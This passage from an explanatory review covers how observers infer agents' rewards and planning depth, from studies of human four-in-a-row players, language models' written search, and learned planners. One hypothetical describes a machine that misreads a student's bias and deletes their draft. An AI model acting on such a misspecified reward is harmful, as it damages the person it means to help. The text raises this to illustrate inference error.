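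The puzzle with keys gives better evidence about the model of the agent. After a quarter of the actions, the limited-search method was right in 74 per cent of cases, and the Boltzmann planner with advance information was right in 44 per cent. The limited-search method also ranked the true goal first for 79 per cent of the paths that five people took through the puzzles, although nobody knew how they planned.

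### Short mistakes look like noise

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added slips in carrying out a plan and temporary confusion about the goal, such as spelling "paer" when the goal is "pear". In the puzzle with keys, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with those of people who watched the agents.

One agent used up a key while heading for a red gem and could then no longer reach the gem. Human observers recognised that the red gem was its goal when it opened the door. The Boltzmann model's estimate of the goal shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one within reach. Under this model, an irreversible mistake counts as evidence that the agent did not want what it lost.

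In the word-spelling task, the full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.86, but the Boltzmann model did nearly as well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the mistakes in these plans were too brief, because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which a model can easily explain as random slips. An observer therefore needs to see mistakes that last several steps to distinguish a short search from noise. The researchers chose each model's settings to fit the human judgements, so the correlations show how people interpret mistakes, not whether an observer can measure an agent's actual search depth.

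### Inferring depth from moves in a board game

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated depth for real people. Their game, four-in-a-row, resembles noughts and crosses on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search it completely.

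In the model, a player scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to complete the line, and multiplying each count by a weight. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The player follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and considers every legal move at its end.
2. It scores the resulting positions and drops moves that are much worse than the best one.
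3. It updates the earlier moves on the line, assuming that each side picks its best option.
4. It stops with a fixed probability, or else returns to the first step.

Suppose the modelled player scores two candidate moves at 2.3 and 1.8. It examines the opponent's replies to the first and finds one that lowers the score to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the player examines that one next. The player also makes human-like errors, because it overlooks some patterns at random, adds noise to every score and occasionally moves without thinking.

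The researchers measure depth indirectly, because it is not one of the model's ten parameters. They fit the parameters to a person's moves, run the fitted model on 5,482 positions, and measure the average length of the line it considers best. This depth depends mostly on the probability of stopping, and it can be far smaller than the budget because the search also uses rounds on alternatives. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that the average fitted budget of 636 rounds corresponds to a depth of about five moves.

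An agent's moves show how far ahead it looks only in positions where a longer search would change its choice. In one of the study's examples, the move that looks best without search loses, while the search model's top choice leads to a draw. A player can discover this only by working through a forced sequence of ten moves.

The model has so many hidden sources of randomness that the researchers could not calculate the probability of a person's move directly. Instead, they had the model play the same position repeatedly until it made the move the person had made. The more attempts this takes, the less probable the move is under the model's settings. Fitting one person's games took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

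The fitted model predicted 40.8 per cent of 40 people's moves in games left out of the fitting. It also predicted, to some extent, how long people thought and which squares they looked at. These are useful checks because the researchers fitted the model only to moves.

### Expertise and the meaning of a depth of five

Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and better attention for 46, with a small loss from changes in the pattern weights. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth also rose with experience, but their pattern weights improved too, because they had started with worse ones.

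The estimated depths are less certain than the finding that depth increases with expertise. The model estimates that most people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, which is more than the players reported. It stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice is settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimated depths fell. Moves alone cannot determine how strict such a rule should be, but depth still increased with expertise under a range of rules.

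Depth also varies between tasks. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) had people draw a path through a grid to collect gems without crossing the same point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by going to the nearest gem each time, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared each player's path before the first backtrack with the paths of eight planners, which looked one to eight gems ahead.

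For each group of puzzles, the planner with the minimum depth needed fitted the 65 participants best. This is partly because the participants succeeded, and a shallower planner cannot solve the puzzles. Even so, it is unwise to treat the depth n fitted in an easy task as the limit of what a person can do in a harder one.

### Search that a language model writes down

Nobody can see the search in a human player's head, but many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and in a game this text often contains lines of play. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the search that a model writes down with the search that explains its moves.

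The researchers held a four-in-a-row tournament between 27 language models, with four games for every pair. Companies provide only summaries of the reasoning for 13 of the models, so the analysis covered the other 14, which produced 9,696 reasoning traces in 1,092 games. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves considered, the replies to them, and so on. A person also converted 140 of the traces, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's 98.6 per cent of the time and were identical 75 per cent of the time.

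The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models. A ply is one move by one player, so a depth of 2 covers the model's move and the opponent's reply. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. After accounting for this, the researchers detected no effect of depth on winning, but with so few models, they could have missed a modest one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these language models search less deeply than people, who reach 4 to 6 plies in the earlier study. They acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. The human depths come from fitting a search model to moves and depend on that model's stopping rule, while the language models' depths come from counting moves in a text.

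*TsuGO* (2026) builds similar trees from models' answers to problems in the board game Go, and defines reading depth as the length of the longest line of moves in the tree. This depth shows how far the written analysis goes, but not whether the model uses it. Chen and colleagues studied that question by fitting four rules for choosing a move.

### Four ways to use the tree

All four rules score positions by counting patterns, much as in the study of human players. They differ in which positions they score:

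- The full-tree rule scores the ends of all the lines and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option.
- The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each candidate move.
- The discount rule mixes a position's own score with the value of what follows, giving the latter a weight w between 0 and 1.
- The no-tree rule ignores the written search and scores every legal move.

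Suppose the trace contains two candidate moves. Move A leads to a position that scores 3, but the opponent's best reply lowers the score to −2. Move B leads to a position that scores 1, and the best reply lowers the score to 0. With Boltzmann choice and α = 1, the myopic rule picks A with probability 0.88 and the full-tree rule picks it with probability 0.12. Under the discount rule with w = 0.5, both moves are worth 0.5, so each is picked half the time.

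One of the 14 models produced too few usable trees. For each of the other 13, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule, and the fitted weight w was close to zero. On turns where the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The candidate moves in the written search still helped to predict the choice.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their method could have detected a model that used the whole tree. They simulated moves under each rule, using the real trees and fitted settings, and then fitted both rules to the simulated moves. The rule that had produced the moves fitted better for all 13 models when it was the full-tree rule, and for 12 when it was the myopic rule. The exception, Kimi-K2-Instruct, had only 211 usable turns. The myopic rule's better fit to the real moves is therefore unlikely to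 be an artifact of the fitting procedure, although this check cannot rule out rules that they did not test.

How positions are scored matters more. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 general features in place of the patterns that had worked for people. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model, and w was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. The researchers call these weights small, but 0.44 gives what follows a position nearly as much influence as the position itself. For that model, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the claim that deep positions don't matter depends on how the researchers score the board.

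A myopic rule can also take the opponent's next move into account without searching for it. If three of the opponent's pieces stand in a row with an empty square beside them, a player can give that pattern a very bad score and so avoid leaving it on the board. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. A model that fits the myopic rule well may therefore still account for what comes next.

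### Depth without a noise parameter

None of the four rules has a parameter for noise. Chen and colleagues left it out because it cannot be estimated separately from the size of the pattern weights, just as α cannot be estimated separately from the size of rewards. Van Opheusden and colleagues fix the amount of noise in their scores for a similar reason. Doubling that noise would have the same effect as halving both the pattern weights and the threshold for dropping moves.

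Even if the observer knows that both players want to win, this tie remains, because the observer still has to estimate how strongly each pattern affects a player's choice. The observer can compare the weights only as ratios, such as the value of three in a row relative to four.

The weight w does not have this problem. Doubling every score doubles the values the discount rule calculates, whatever w is, so a change in scale cannot offset a change in w. In the example with moves A and B, doubling the scores makes an agent using the myopic rule choose A more consistently, but never makes it prefer B. An observer can therefore estimate how much an agent relies on deeper positions without knowing how noisy it is, provided the scoring method is right.

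### Removing paragraphs from the reasoning

A good fit does not prove that the written reasoning causes the move, since a model might choose a move first and write the analysis afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested this on three models by deleting paragraphs from a trace and having the model choose a move again from the remaining text. They always deleted the final decision so that the model could not copy it. The table shows how often the move changed for each model.

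| Further change to the trace | Analysis of the chosen move | Longest analysis of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole analysis | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Restore paragraphs about the model's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also restore paragraphs about the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves. The analysis of the chosen move clearly matters, but the paragraphs about the first move were enough to restore almost all of its effect. Even without any of the analysis, the models repeated their original move in about 40 to 68 per cent of turns, so much of the choice did not depend on the analysis.

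The test shows which text a model relies on when it chooses a move, but it reveals less about how the model arrived at that text. A paragraph that calls a move strong may mention only that move, even if the model wrote it after working through several replies. Restoring the paragraph would then also restore the conclusion of the deeper search. To rule this out, the researchers would have to remove the deeper analysis and have the model rewrite everything that followed, including its verdict on the move.

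A model can also choose a good move after writing a wrong analysis. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives examples from a model trained on a game with a 3-by-3 board. In one, the model wrote that the board had two O pieces and one empty square when it had one O and six empty squares, but it still chose the best move. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring long sequences of future moves may be sensible if a model's picture of the board becomes less reliable with every imagined move.

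An observer would have needed both the moves and the traces to find that the models had written out deeper lines but made little use of them. The moves alone could have shown that a myopic rule fits, but an observer who had only the traces would have credited some models with a lookahead of more than three plies.

These results cover one game and 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The analysis excluded the tournament's proprietary models because their full reasoning was not available. Newer models, or the same models on another task, may use more of what they write.

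### When the goal is also unknown

In four-in-a-row, depth is much easier to estimate when the observer knows that both players are trying to win. A player who could have blocked the opponent's winning move but didn't must then have overlooked it or searched too little. But a parent playing against a small child may leave the winning move open because they missed it or because they want the child to win. In the second case, a model that assumes the parent wants to win will underestimate how far ahead the parent looked.

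The observer can tell a short lookahead from a wish to lose by comparing positions where a threat is easy to see with positions where finding it takes a longer search. A parent with a short lookahead will block the obvious threats and miss the others, while a parent who wants to lose will leave both kinds open. As with the two mazes with the orange star, the comparison requires that the difficulty of the search changes while how much the agent wants the result stays the same.

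Of the studies described here, only Jacob and colleagues, using a simulated maze, tested whether an observer can recover both the depth and the reward of agents whose goals are unknown. The estimated budgets were almost exactly right, and the researchers attribute the remaining prediction errors to the estimated rewards. Some errors were unavoidable because the simulated agents chose partly at random. But if the researchers are right, an observer can estimate an agent's depth quite accurately and still misjudge its reward.

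## Learning the planner from data

An observer can train a flexible planner on the agent's behaviour and let it learn whatever flaws the agent's planning has, instead of listing possible planners in advance as every method discussed so far does. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) were the first to test this idea directly, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

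They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the work takes longer than expected. An observer that considers hyperbolic discounting as the only possible bias might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

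### A neural network that plans

Shah and colleagues needed a planner they could train by gradient descent, which improves the fit to the data through many small changes. So they used a value iteration network, which Tamar, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016).

Value iteration is a standard planning method that starts by giving every state a value of 0. In each round, it works out the value of every action as the immediate reward plus the current value of the next state, and then gives each state the value of its best action. In the corridor with the red door worth 4, the blue door worth 10 and a reward of −1 per step, the values develop like this:

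| Round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

After two rounds, the best action on square 1 is still to go left to the red door, but after three it is to go right. The number of rounds is therefore the planner's lookahead.

The network performs the same calculation on a map. Each action has a filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies around every square. The filter for "right" copies the value of the square to the right, or spreads its weight over several squares if the move may fail. The network keeps the largest result across actions for each square and repeats the process. Because training sets the weights, they can encode an agent's false beliefs about where its moves lead. If one move in five fails but the filter gives the intended square a weight of 0.95, the network plans like an agent that overestimates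 how often its moves succeed.

Hyperbolic discounting fits this design less well because the network uses the same filters in every round, so each step of delay shrinks values by the same factor. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said his networks could not reproduce the simulated biases exactly but would come very close. He also thought the networks' ten rounds were too few for fully optimal planning on his maps.

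### One planner for all tasks

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the agent plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks, so a single planner has to explain its behaviour in thousands of them. This still allows a planner that contains a separate rule for every task, so they rely on training to favour simpler planners, partly through a mild penalty on large weights. Shah told Filan that he could not formally define planning "in the same way". The assumption is also strong for people, who may use different shortcuts in different kinds of task.

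Even if the observer assumes a single simple planner, behaviour alone can't distinguish it from its negated twin, which minimises the opposite reward and so acts identically. The observer can rule out the twin by learning the agent's rewards in some tasks from another source, or by assuming that the agent plans almost optimally. Each approach leads to a different algorithm.

With known rewards (Algorithm 1), the program does the following:

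1. It gives the network the maps and rewards of the known tasks, and adjusts the weights until the network's policies match the agent's.
2. It freezes the weights.
3. For each remaining task, it adjusts a guessed reward map until the frozen planner's policy matches the agent's.

With a near-optimal start (Algorithm 2), it does this:

1. It generates random tasks and computes the optimal policy for each.
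2. It trains the network to reproduce these policies.
3. It freezes the weights and finds the reward maps that best explain the agent's behaviour under this planner.
4. It unfreezes the weights and adjusts them together with the reward maps.

The second algorithm uses the assumption of near-optimality only to choose a starting point. Small changes from there should lead to a planner close to the optimal one, but how close depends on the length of training and the size of the changes. Filan suggested penalising the distance from the optimal planner's weights instead, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control.

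### Twelve simulated agents

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven reward squares, some with negative rewards. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and a move sometimes took it sideways instead of in the direction it chose.

The experiments used six types of agent: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one with a short lookahead, one that overestimated how reliable its moves were, and one that underestimated this. Each type had versions with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve agents. For each agent, the observer received 8,000 demonstrations, each a full policy for one task. The known-rewards algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 of them, with their rewards, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The algorithm with the near-optimal start used all 8,000 without rewards,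 plus 7,000 simulated optimal policies. Each experiment was run ten times.

They scored each inferred reward by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much true reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that the score depends mostly on finding the most valuable square, so a high score does not mean the whole reward map is right.

The comparison included networks trained on simulated optimal or Boltzmann agents and then frozen, which amounts to assuming that the agent plans in one of those ways. It also included exact value iteration, slightly smoothed so that gradient descent would work. The table averages the percentages in the paper's appendix.

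| Planner used to infer rewards | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact value iteration | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, both learned planners beat both assumed ones. But the one with the near-optimal start seems to have learned mainly whether the agent was noisy. Before the joint adjustment, it is the same planner as in the table's first row. The adjustment adds 38 points for the noisy agents and almost nothing for the others, and the resulting score for noisy agents is only one point above that of the network that assumes Boltzmann noise.

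The clearest evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the learned planner recovered 98.5 per cent for the naive agent and 98.8 per cent for the sophisticated one, while the network that assumed Boltzmann noise recovered 77.3 and 74.5 per cent. The entire advantage of knowing some rewards comes from these two agents. For the other ten, the near-optimal start did slightly better on average (88.4 against 87.7). Shah had expected known rewards to help much more. The paper's explanation is that most of the simulated agents are close to optimal, and only the near-optimal start makes use of this.

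### The cost of an approximate planner

The paper's abstract concludes that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. This conclusion is based on results for the optimal agent, where exact value iteration recovers 98.1 per cent of the attainable reward and the known-rewards algorithm recovers 86.9 per cent. The text gives 86.2 per cent for the near-optimal start, but the appendix gives that figure for coordinate ascent, a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and the rewards. The version that adjusts both together, which the paper treats as the original algorithm, recovers 88.5 per cent.

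The abstract's conclusion also holds for the biased agents without noise. Exact value iteration assumes that they plan optimally, yet it recovers 87.5 per cent for the myopic agent and 96 to 99 per cent for the other four. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work so well here because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, even if it takes an odd route.

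Averaged over all twelve agents, however, the order reverses, and the planner learned with known rewards recovers 89.5 per cent, against 71.9 for exact value iteration. Exact value iteration recovers only 8.7 per cent for the agent whose only flaw is Boltzmann noise, perhaps because it models an agent that makes far fewer errors. Learning the planner therefore lowers the share recovered by about 9 points when the agent makes no random errors and raises it by about 44 when it does.

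This comparison is a little unfair to exact planners because it left out the natural choice for a noisy agent, an exact planner with Boltzmann noise. Shah said in the interview that someone who assumed Boltzmann noise would do better without a network. The results support using a learned planner mainly when the observer does not know how noisy the agent is.

### Good predictions from a useless reward

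Shah and colleagues also adjusted the planner and the rewards together from a random start, without first training the planner to plan optimally. This recovered 2.6 per cent of the attainable reward. A random reward map would do about as well, because the positive and negative rewards roughly balance.

Yet when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards in place, this version predicted the agents' actions better than any other.

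| Method | Reward recovered (%) | Actions predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, random start | 2.6 | 69.1 |
| Joint training, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 61.2 |
| Learned with known rewards | 89.5 | 60.0 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Network, assumed optimal | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Exact value iteration | 71.9 | 24.1 |

The random start predicted actions on new maps best for each of the twelve agents. Exact value iteration predicted only 26 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, little better than guessing among five, though it recovered almost all of that agent's reward. Prediction is hard in these grids because several actions are often equally good. Even so, an observer who chose a method by its accuracy on new maps would have picked the random start, whose inferred reward was useless.

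A learned planner and an inferred reward can both be wrong and still predict behavior well together, if their errors cancel. Suppose the inferred reward map puts its highest value one square to the left of the agent's goal, and the learned planner always heads for the square to the right of the highest value. The predictions are correct regardless of where the walls are. But a perfect planner given this map will stop one square to the left of the goal and usually collect nothing. A value iteration network can represent the faulty planner, because a filter can shift a map by one square.

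The recovered share was 2.6 per cent for all twelve agents, whatever the network learned. This suggests that the agents' behaviour had almost no effect on where the inferred rewards would send a perfect planner. Moving the walls did not reveal the problem because the learned planner and the learned reward were still used together. The problem appears only when the reward is used with a different planner, as a machine does when trying to help an agent avoid its mistakes.

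### From behaviour straight to rewards

Known rewards prevent this kind of cancellation because they fix the meaning of the planner's input. But an observer who has them may not need to learn a planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes in behaviour and returns the reward.

They reran the gridworld test with 5,000 tasks for training, 2,000 for checking progress during training and 1,000 for inference, and repeated it 30 times. Their method came close to the maximum for every type of agent and matched or beat the known-rewards algorithm of Shah and colleagues in all twelve cases. They suspect it did better because it avoids the approximate planner.

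Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the method returns the average reward under the posterior, with the mix of training tasks acting as the prior. Suppose that among the training agents who behave in a certain way, a third value some outcome at 9 and the rest value it at 3. The network will return 5, which is wrong for all of them. Its output also doesn't show that their values differ, whereas a joint posterior would show both values and the planner settings that go with each.

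A reward can be inferred even when the agent never attempts the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to carry an object to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target without picking anything up. A new policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

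This experiment used 1,280 training tasks, each with rewards for 10,000 states, which a simulator can easily supply. People's rewards are rarely known outside games played for points, and the method works only if people behave in new tasks as they did in those games. When the labelled states didn't cover everything a policy might try, the inferred reward sometimes contained errors that the new policy exploited.

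### Large records of human choices

Researchers who train networks on data from real people have mostly aimed to predict behaviour. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) used 10.9 million games of four-in-a-row that 1.2 million people had played on their phones. Their largest network predicted 41.7 per cent of moves in games it was not trained on. It maps the board directly to a move, so it has no explicit search and no reward that can be read off.

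The network is still useful to an observer who prefers a written-out planner. When a planning model mispredicts a move, the move may have been random or the model may lack something. The model is more likely to lack something if the network predicts the move correctly. Kuperwajs and colleagues used positions where only the network was right to find three additions to the search model from the earlier study of the game. One of them, called defensive weighting, closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network. Here the data helped extend the list of flaws instead of replacing it, but the researchers assumed throughout that players were trying to win.

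Another approach is to start with a known model and let a network correct it. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) first train a network to imitate a Bayesian model, then continue training it on people's answers. In one of their tasks, people saw a few numbers from a hidden program and judged which others it might produce. The hybrid's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's judgements, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers.

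This resembles the near-optimal start, and an observer could try the same method with a planner that already includes discounting or false beliefs. However, the second stage can change any part of the original model. That is harmless when the aim is to predict judgements. If the network also had to infer a hidden reward, its predictions could improve while the inferred reward stopped representing what the agent wants, as happened with the random start.

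A more restricted hybrid keeps the bias explicit and learns the rest. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modeled an agent with biased attention to surrounding objects and used deep reinforcement learning to compute how it would act. They inferred the attentional strategies of artificial drivers in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but did not test the method on human drivers.

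### Rewards and lookahead from real people

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, come closest to learning a reward and a flawed planner together from people. In one of their simulated tasks, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. The model assumes that people look a limited number of steps ahead and that this number depends on the situation. It learns everything else in two stages:

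1. One network learns to tell people's actions from those of four artificial policies, and part of this network serves as the reward. Each policy learns to collect that reward, counting it step by step up to its own lookahead depth and using a learned estimate for what comes later.
2. With the policies frozen, another network learns how much weight to give each depth in each situation, so that the mixture matches what people did.

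The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the pedestrians, and 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, for the drivers. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes left out of training.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited lookahead | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
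| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing the depth to vary with the situation helps, but a network that copies people's actions predicts them better. For the drivers, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision predicts better too, also reaching 79.4 per cent. These results don't count against the inferred reward, since a model can predict well without a good reward and vice versa, but they don't support it either.

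The inferred depths are uncertain too. Among the drivers, the more impulsive people were, the more their inferred depth increased when a car was close ahead, with a correlation of 0.42 after accounting for their scores in the task. But estimates of this increase were only weakly consistent across separate training runs on the same data. Among the pedestrians, the corresponding correlation was −0.25 and could easily have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues propose testing the inferred depths by putting people under time pressure, as Keramati and colleagues did.

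None of these studies shows that a learned planner can recover the rewards of real people. Kim and colleagues mainly check their reward by comparing it with the one from the model with unlimited lookahead. The correlation is about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, almost as high as between two runs of their own method. But both models learned from the same behaviour in similar ways, so they could share an error.

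Some evidence suggests that the inferred reward is more than a copy of the behaviour. In the crossing task, it was higher for walking forward than for waiting in all ten situations compared, although people waited more often than they walked forward in six of them. We would expect this if people want to get across but stop for cars. A stronger check would be to compare the inferred reward with the participants' known score, which rose with progress and early finishing and fell with collisions. This check would still be partial, because people may also have wanted to finish the experiment quickly or to enjoy a risky dash across the road.

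## Checking a fitted model and the cost of a wrong planner

Most checks on a fitted model use simulated behaviour, because the observer knows a simulated agent's reward function but rarely knows a real person's. The observer can run these checks before collecting any real data.

### Recovering known settings

To test whether a method can recover an agent's settings, the observer chooses values for them, simulates an agent with those values in the planned experiment, fits the model to the simulated choices and compares the estimates with the true values. The observer repeats this across the whole range of plausible values.

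Suppose an observer with α = 2 wants to estimate a hyperbolic discounter's k from its choices between a reward of 4 after a delay of 1 and a reward of 8 after a delay of 4. An agent with k = 1 takes the small reward with probability 0.69, and so does an agent with k = 2.75. Heavier discounting makes the small reward relatively more attractive, but it also shrinks both values, which makes the choices noisier. The recovery test fails however many choices the observer simulates, because both values of k give the same choice probability. Offering the small reward immediately and the large one a step later fixes this, because the agents then take the small one with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98.

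Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, ran this test on 11 models of how people choose between sooner and later sums of money. They fitted the models to data from three earlier experiments, used the fitted settings to simulate choices in the same experiments, and refitted the models to the simulated choices. The table shows how strongly the true and recovered settings correlated for the exponential and hyperbolic models.

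| Experiment | Choices per person | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used questionnaire | 27 | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| $100 now, or $120 to $500 after 2 to 38 months | 380 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Choices tailored to each person | 300 | almost none for the discount rate |

The tailored experiment did badly despite its length. Its designers chose the options to provoke particular effects, and in two of its three parts most people picked the same option at least 85 per cent of the time. Many settings of the model fit such one-sided choices about equally well.

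A good fit does not guarantee that a model's parameters can be recovered accurately. Ballard and colleagues found that the model that best described people's choices overall subtracts a penalty for delay instead of multiplying by a discount. Even with 380 choices per person, the correlation between true and recovered values was below 0.1 for at least one of its parameters. The amounts of money were known in these tests, so an observer who must also infer the rewards should expect recovery to be harder. The observer should also check the size of the errors, because estimates that are always twice the true value still correlate perfectly with it.

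### Telling rival planners apart

The observer can use the same kind of simulation to test whether comparing planners identifies the right one. Suppose simulated agents make ten choices between the reward of 4 at a delay of 4 and the reward of 8 at a delay of 7, again with α = 2. The table shows how often each planner fits better.

| Planner that made the choices | Exponential fits better | Hyperbolic fits better |
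|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.7 | 74% | 26% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 17% | 83% |

If both planners were equally likely beforehand, a win for the exponential planner is correct 82 per cent of the time and a win for the hyperbolic planner is correct 76 per cent of the time. The check fails if the rows look alike, which often means that one planner is flexible enough to fit anything.

An experiment can pass this check and fail the previous one. In the data Ballard and colleagues used, the exponential and hyperbolic models fitted the first two experiments almost equally well. Those experiments always offered one immediate reward, so they could not show what happens when both rewards are delayed. The tailored experiment delayed both. The hyperbolic model fitted its data much better than the exponential model did, but this experiment recovered the discount rate worst.

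### Ridges and priors

When the reward is unknown too, the observer should plot the joint posterior as well as the marginals. If the plot shows a ridge, a narrow band of combinations that fit about equally well, the data determine a relation between the unknowns but not their separate values. Suppose the observer knows that the small reward is worth 4 and that α = 2, but not what the large reward is worth. The agent takes the small reward 69 per cent of the time at delays of 1 and 4. Each row of this table fits that behaviour exactly.

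| Planner | Large reward is worth | Chance of taking the small reward if both are 1 step away |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 3.6 | 0.69 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 5.6 | 0.07 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | 6.8 | 0.02 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 8.0 | 0.02 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2 | 8.4 | 0.05 |

On a plot of k against the large reward, the rows lie on a single curve, which the marginals would hide.

The observer should then repeat the fit with different priors. If the five rows start out equally probable, they stay equally probable however often the agent repeats the choice, and the probability that the agent values the large reward more is 0.8. If the observer instead starts with a probability of 0.6 for no discounting and 0.1 for each of the other rows, that probability is 0.4. When the conclusion changes with the prior like this, the observer has learned little about the agent.

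### Predictions in a new situation

As the table's last column shows, offering both rewards at the same delay would soon distinguish the first row from the others. Other new situations would help much less. For example, moving the large reward from 4 steps to 5 would raise the chance of taking the small one from 0.69 to 0.79 for the agent with k = 1, while for an agent that doesn't discount it would stay at 0.69. The observer would need over 100 choices to tell these two agents apart reliably.

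Passing such a test is not enough, since a learned planner can predict well on new maps even when the reward inferred with it is useless. The observer should also be suspicious of a surprisingly low α, because a model that omits the agent's actual flaw often treats the flaw's effects as noise, as happened when Alice finally finished her paper on the ninth day.

### The cost of leaving out discounting

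Suppose an observer skips these checks and assumes that the agent does not discount. The agent is really the one with k = 1, rewards of 4 and 8, and α = 2. The observer sees it take the small reward 69 per cent of the time and calculates

2 × (small − large) = ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.8

The observer concludes that the small reward is worth 0.4 more than the large one, when it is worth 4 less. If the observer later has to choose between the two rewards for the agent, with no delay on either, it will choose the small one, and the agent will get 4 less each time.

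Steinhardt and Evans argue that this kind of error, which statisticians call misspecification, can enter through many parts of a model. Their examples go well beyond discounting:

- An observer who wrongly thinks a person could have done something may infer that the person strongly preferred not to.
- A pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex. Software that labels this as a chosen action has already made an assumption about how the pilot's values led to it.
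- Someone walks to a café that has closed. If the observer assumes they knew, they seem to have wanted a walk.
- Someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and seems to enjoy resetting them.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds attitudes to risk, since most methods assume that people are risk-neutral and people often are not.

Long-term plans are also hard to infer from the available data. Online services hold short records of many people, and even their long records leave out most offline activity. A log may show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the job that the reading was for. A model that wrongly attributed the earlier 99 days of boring work to enjoyment would also predict that the person would carry on working even if a shortcut to the goal appeared.

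A new situation would expose that mistake, but Steinhardt and Evans describe one that new situations would not expose. Bob smokes, and would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, but he may not value it. They mention the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period as possible further evidence, but think it is hard to turn this idea into a practical and safe method.

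### Small errors in the planner

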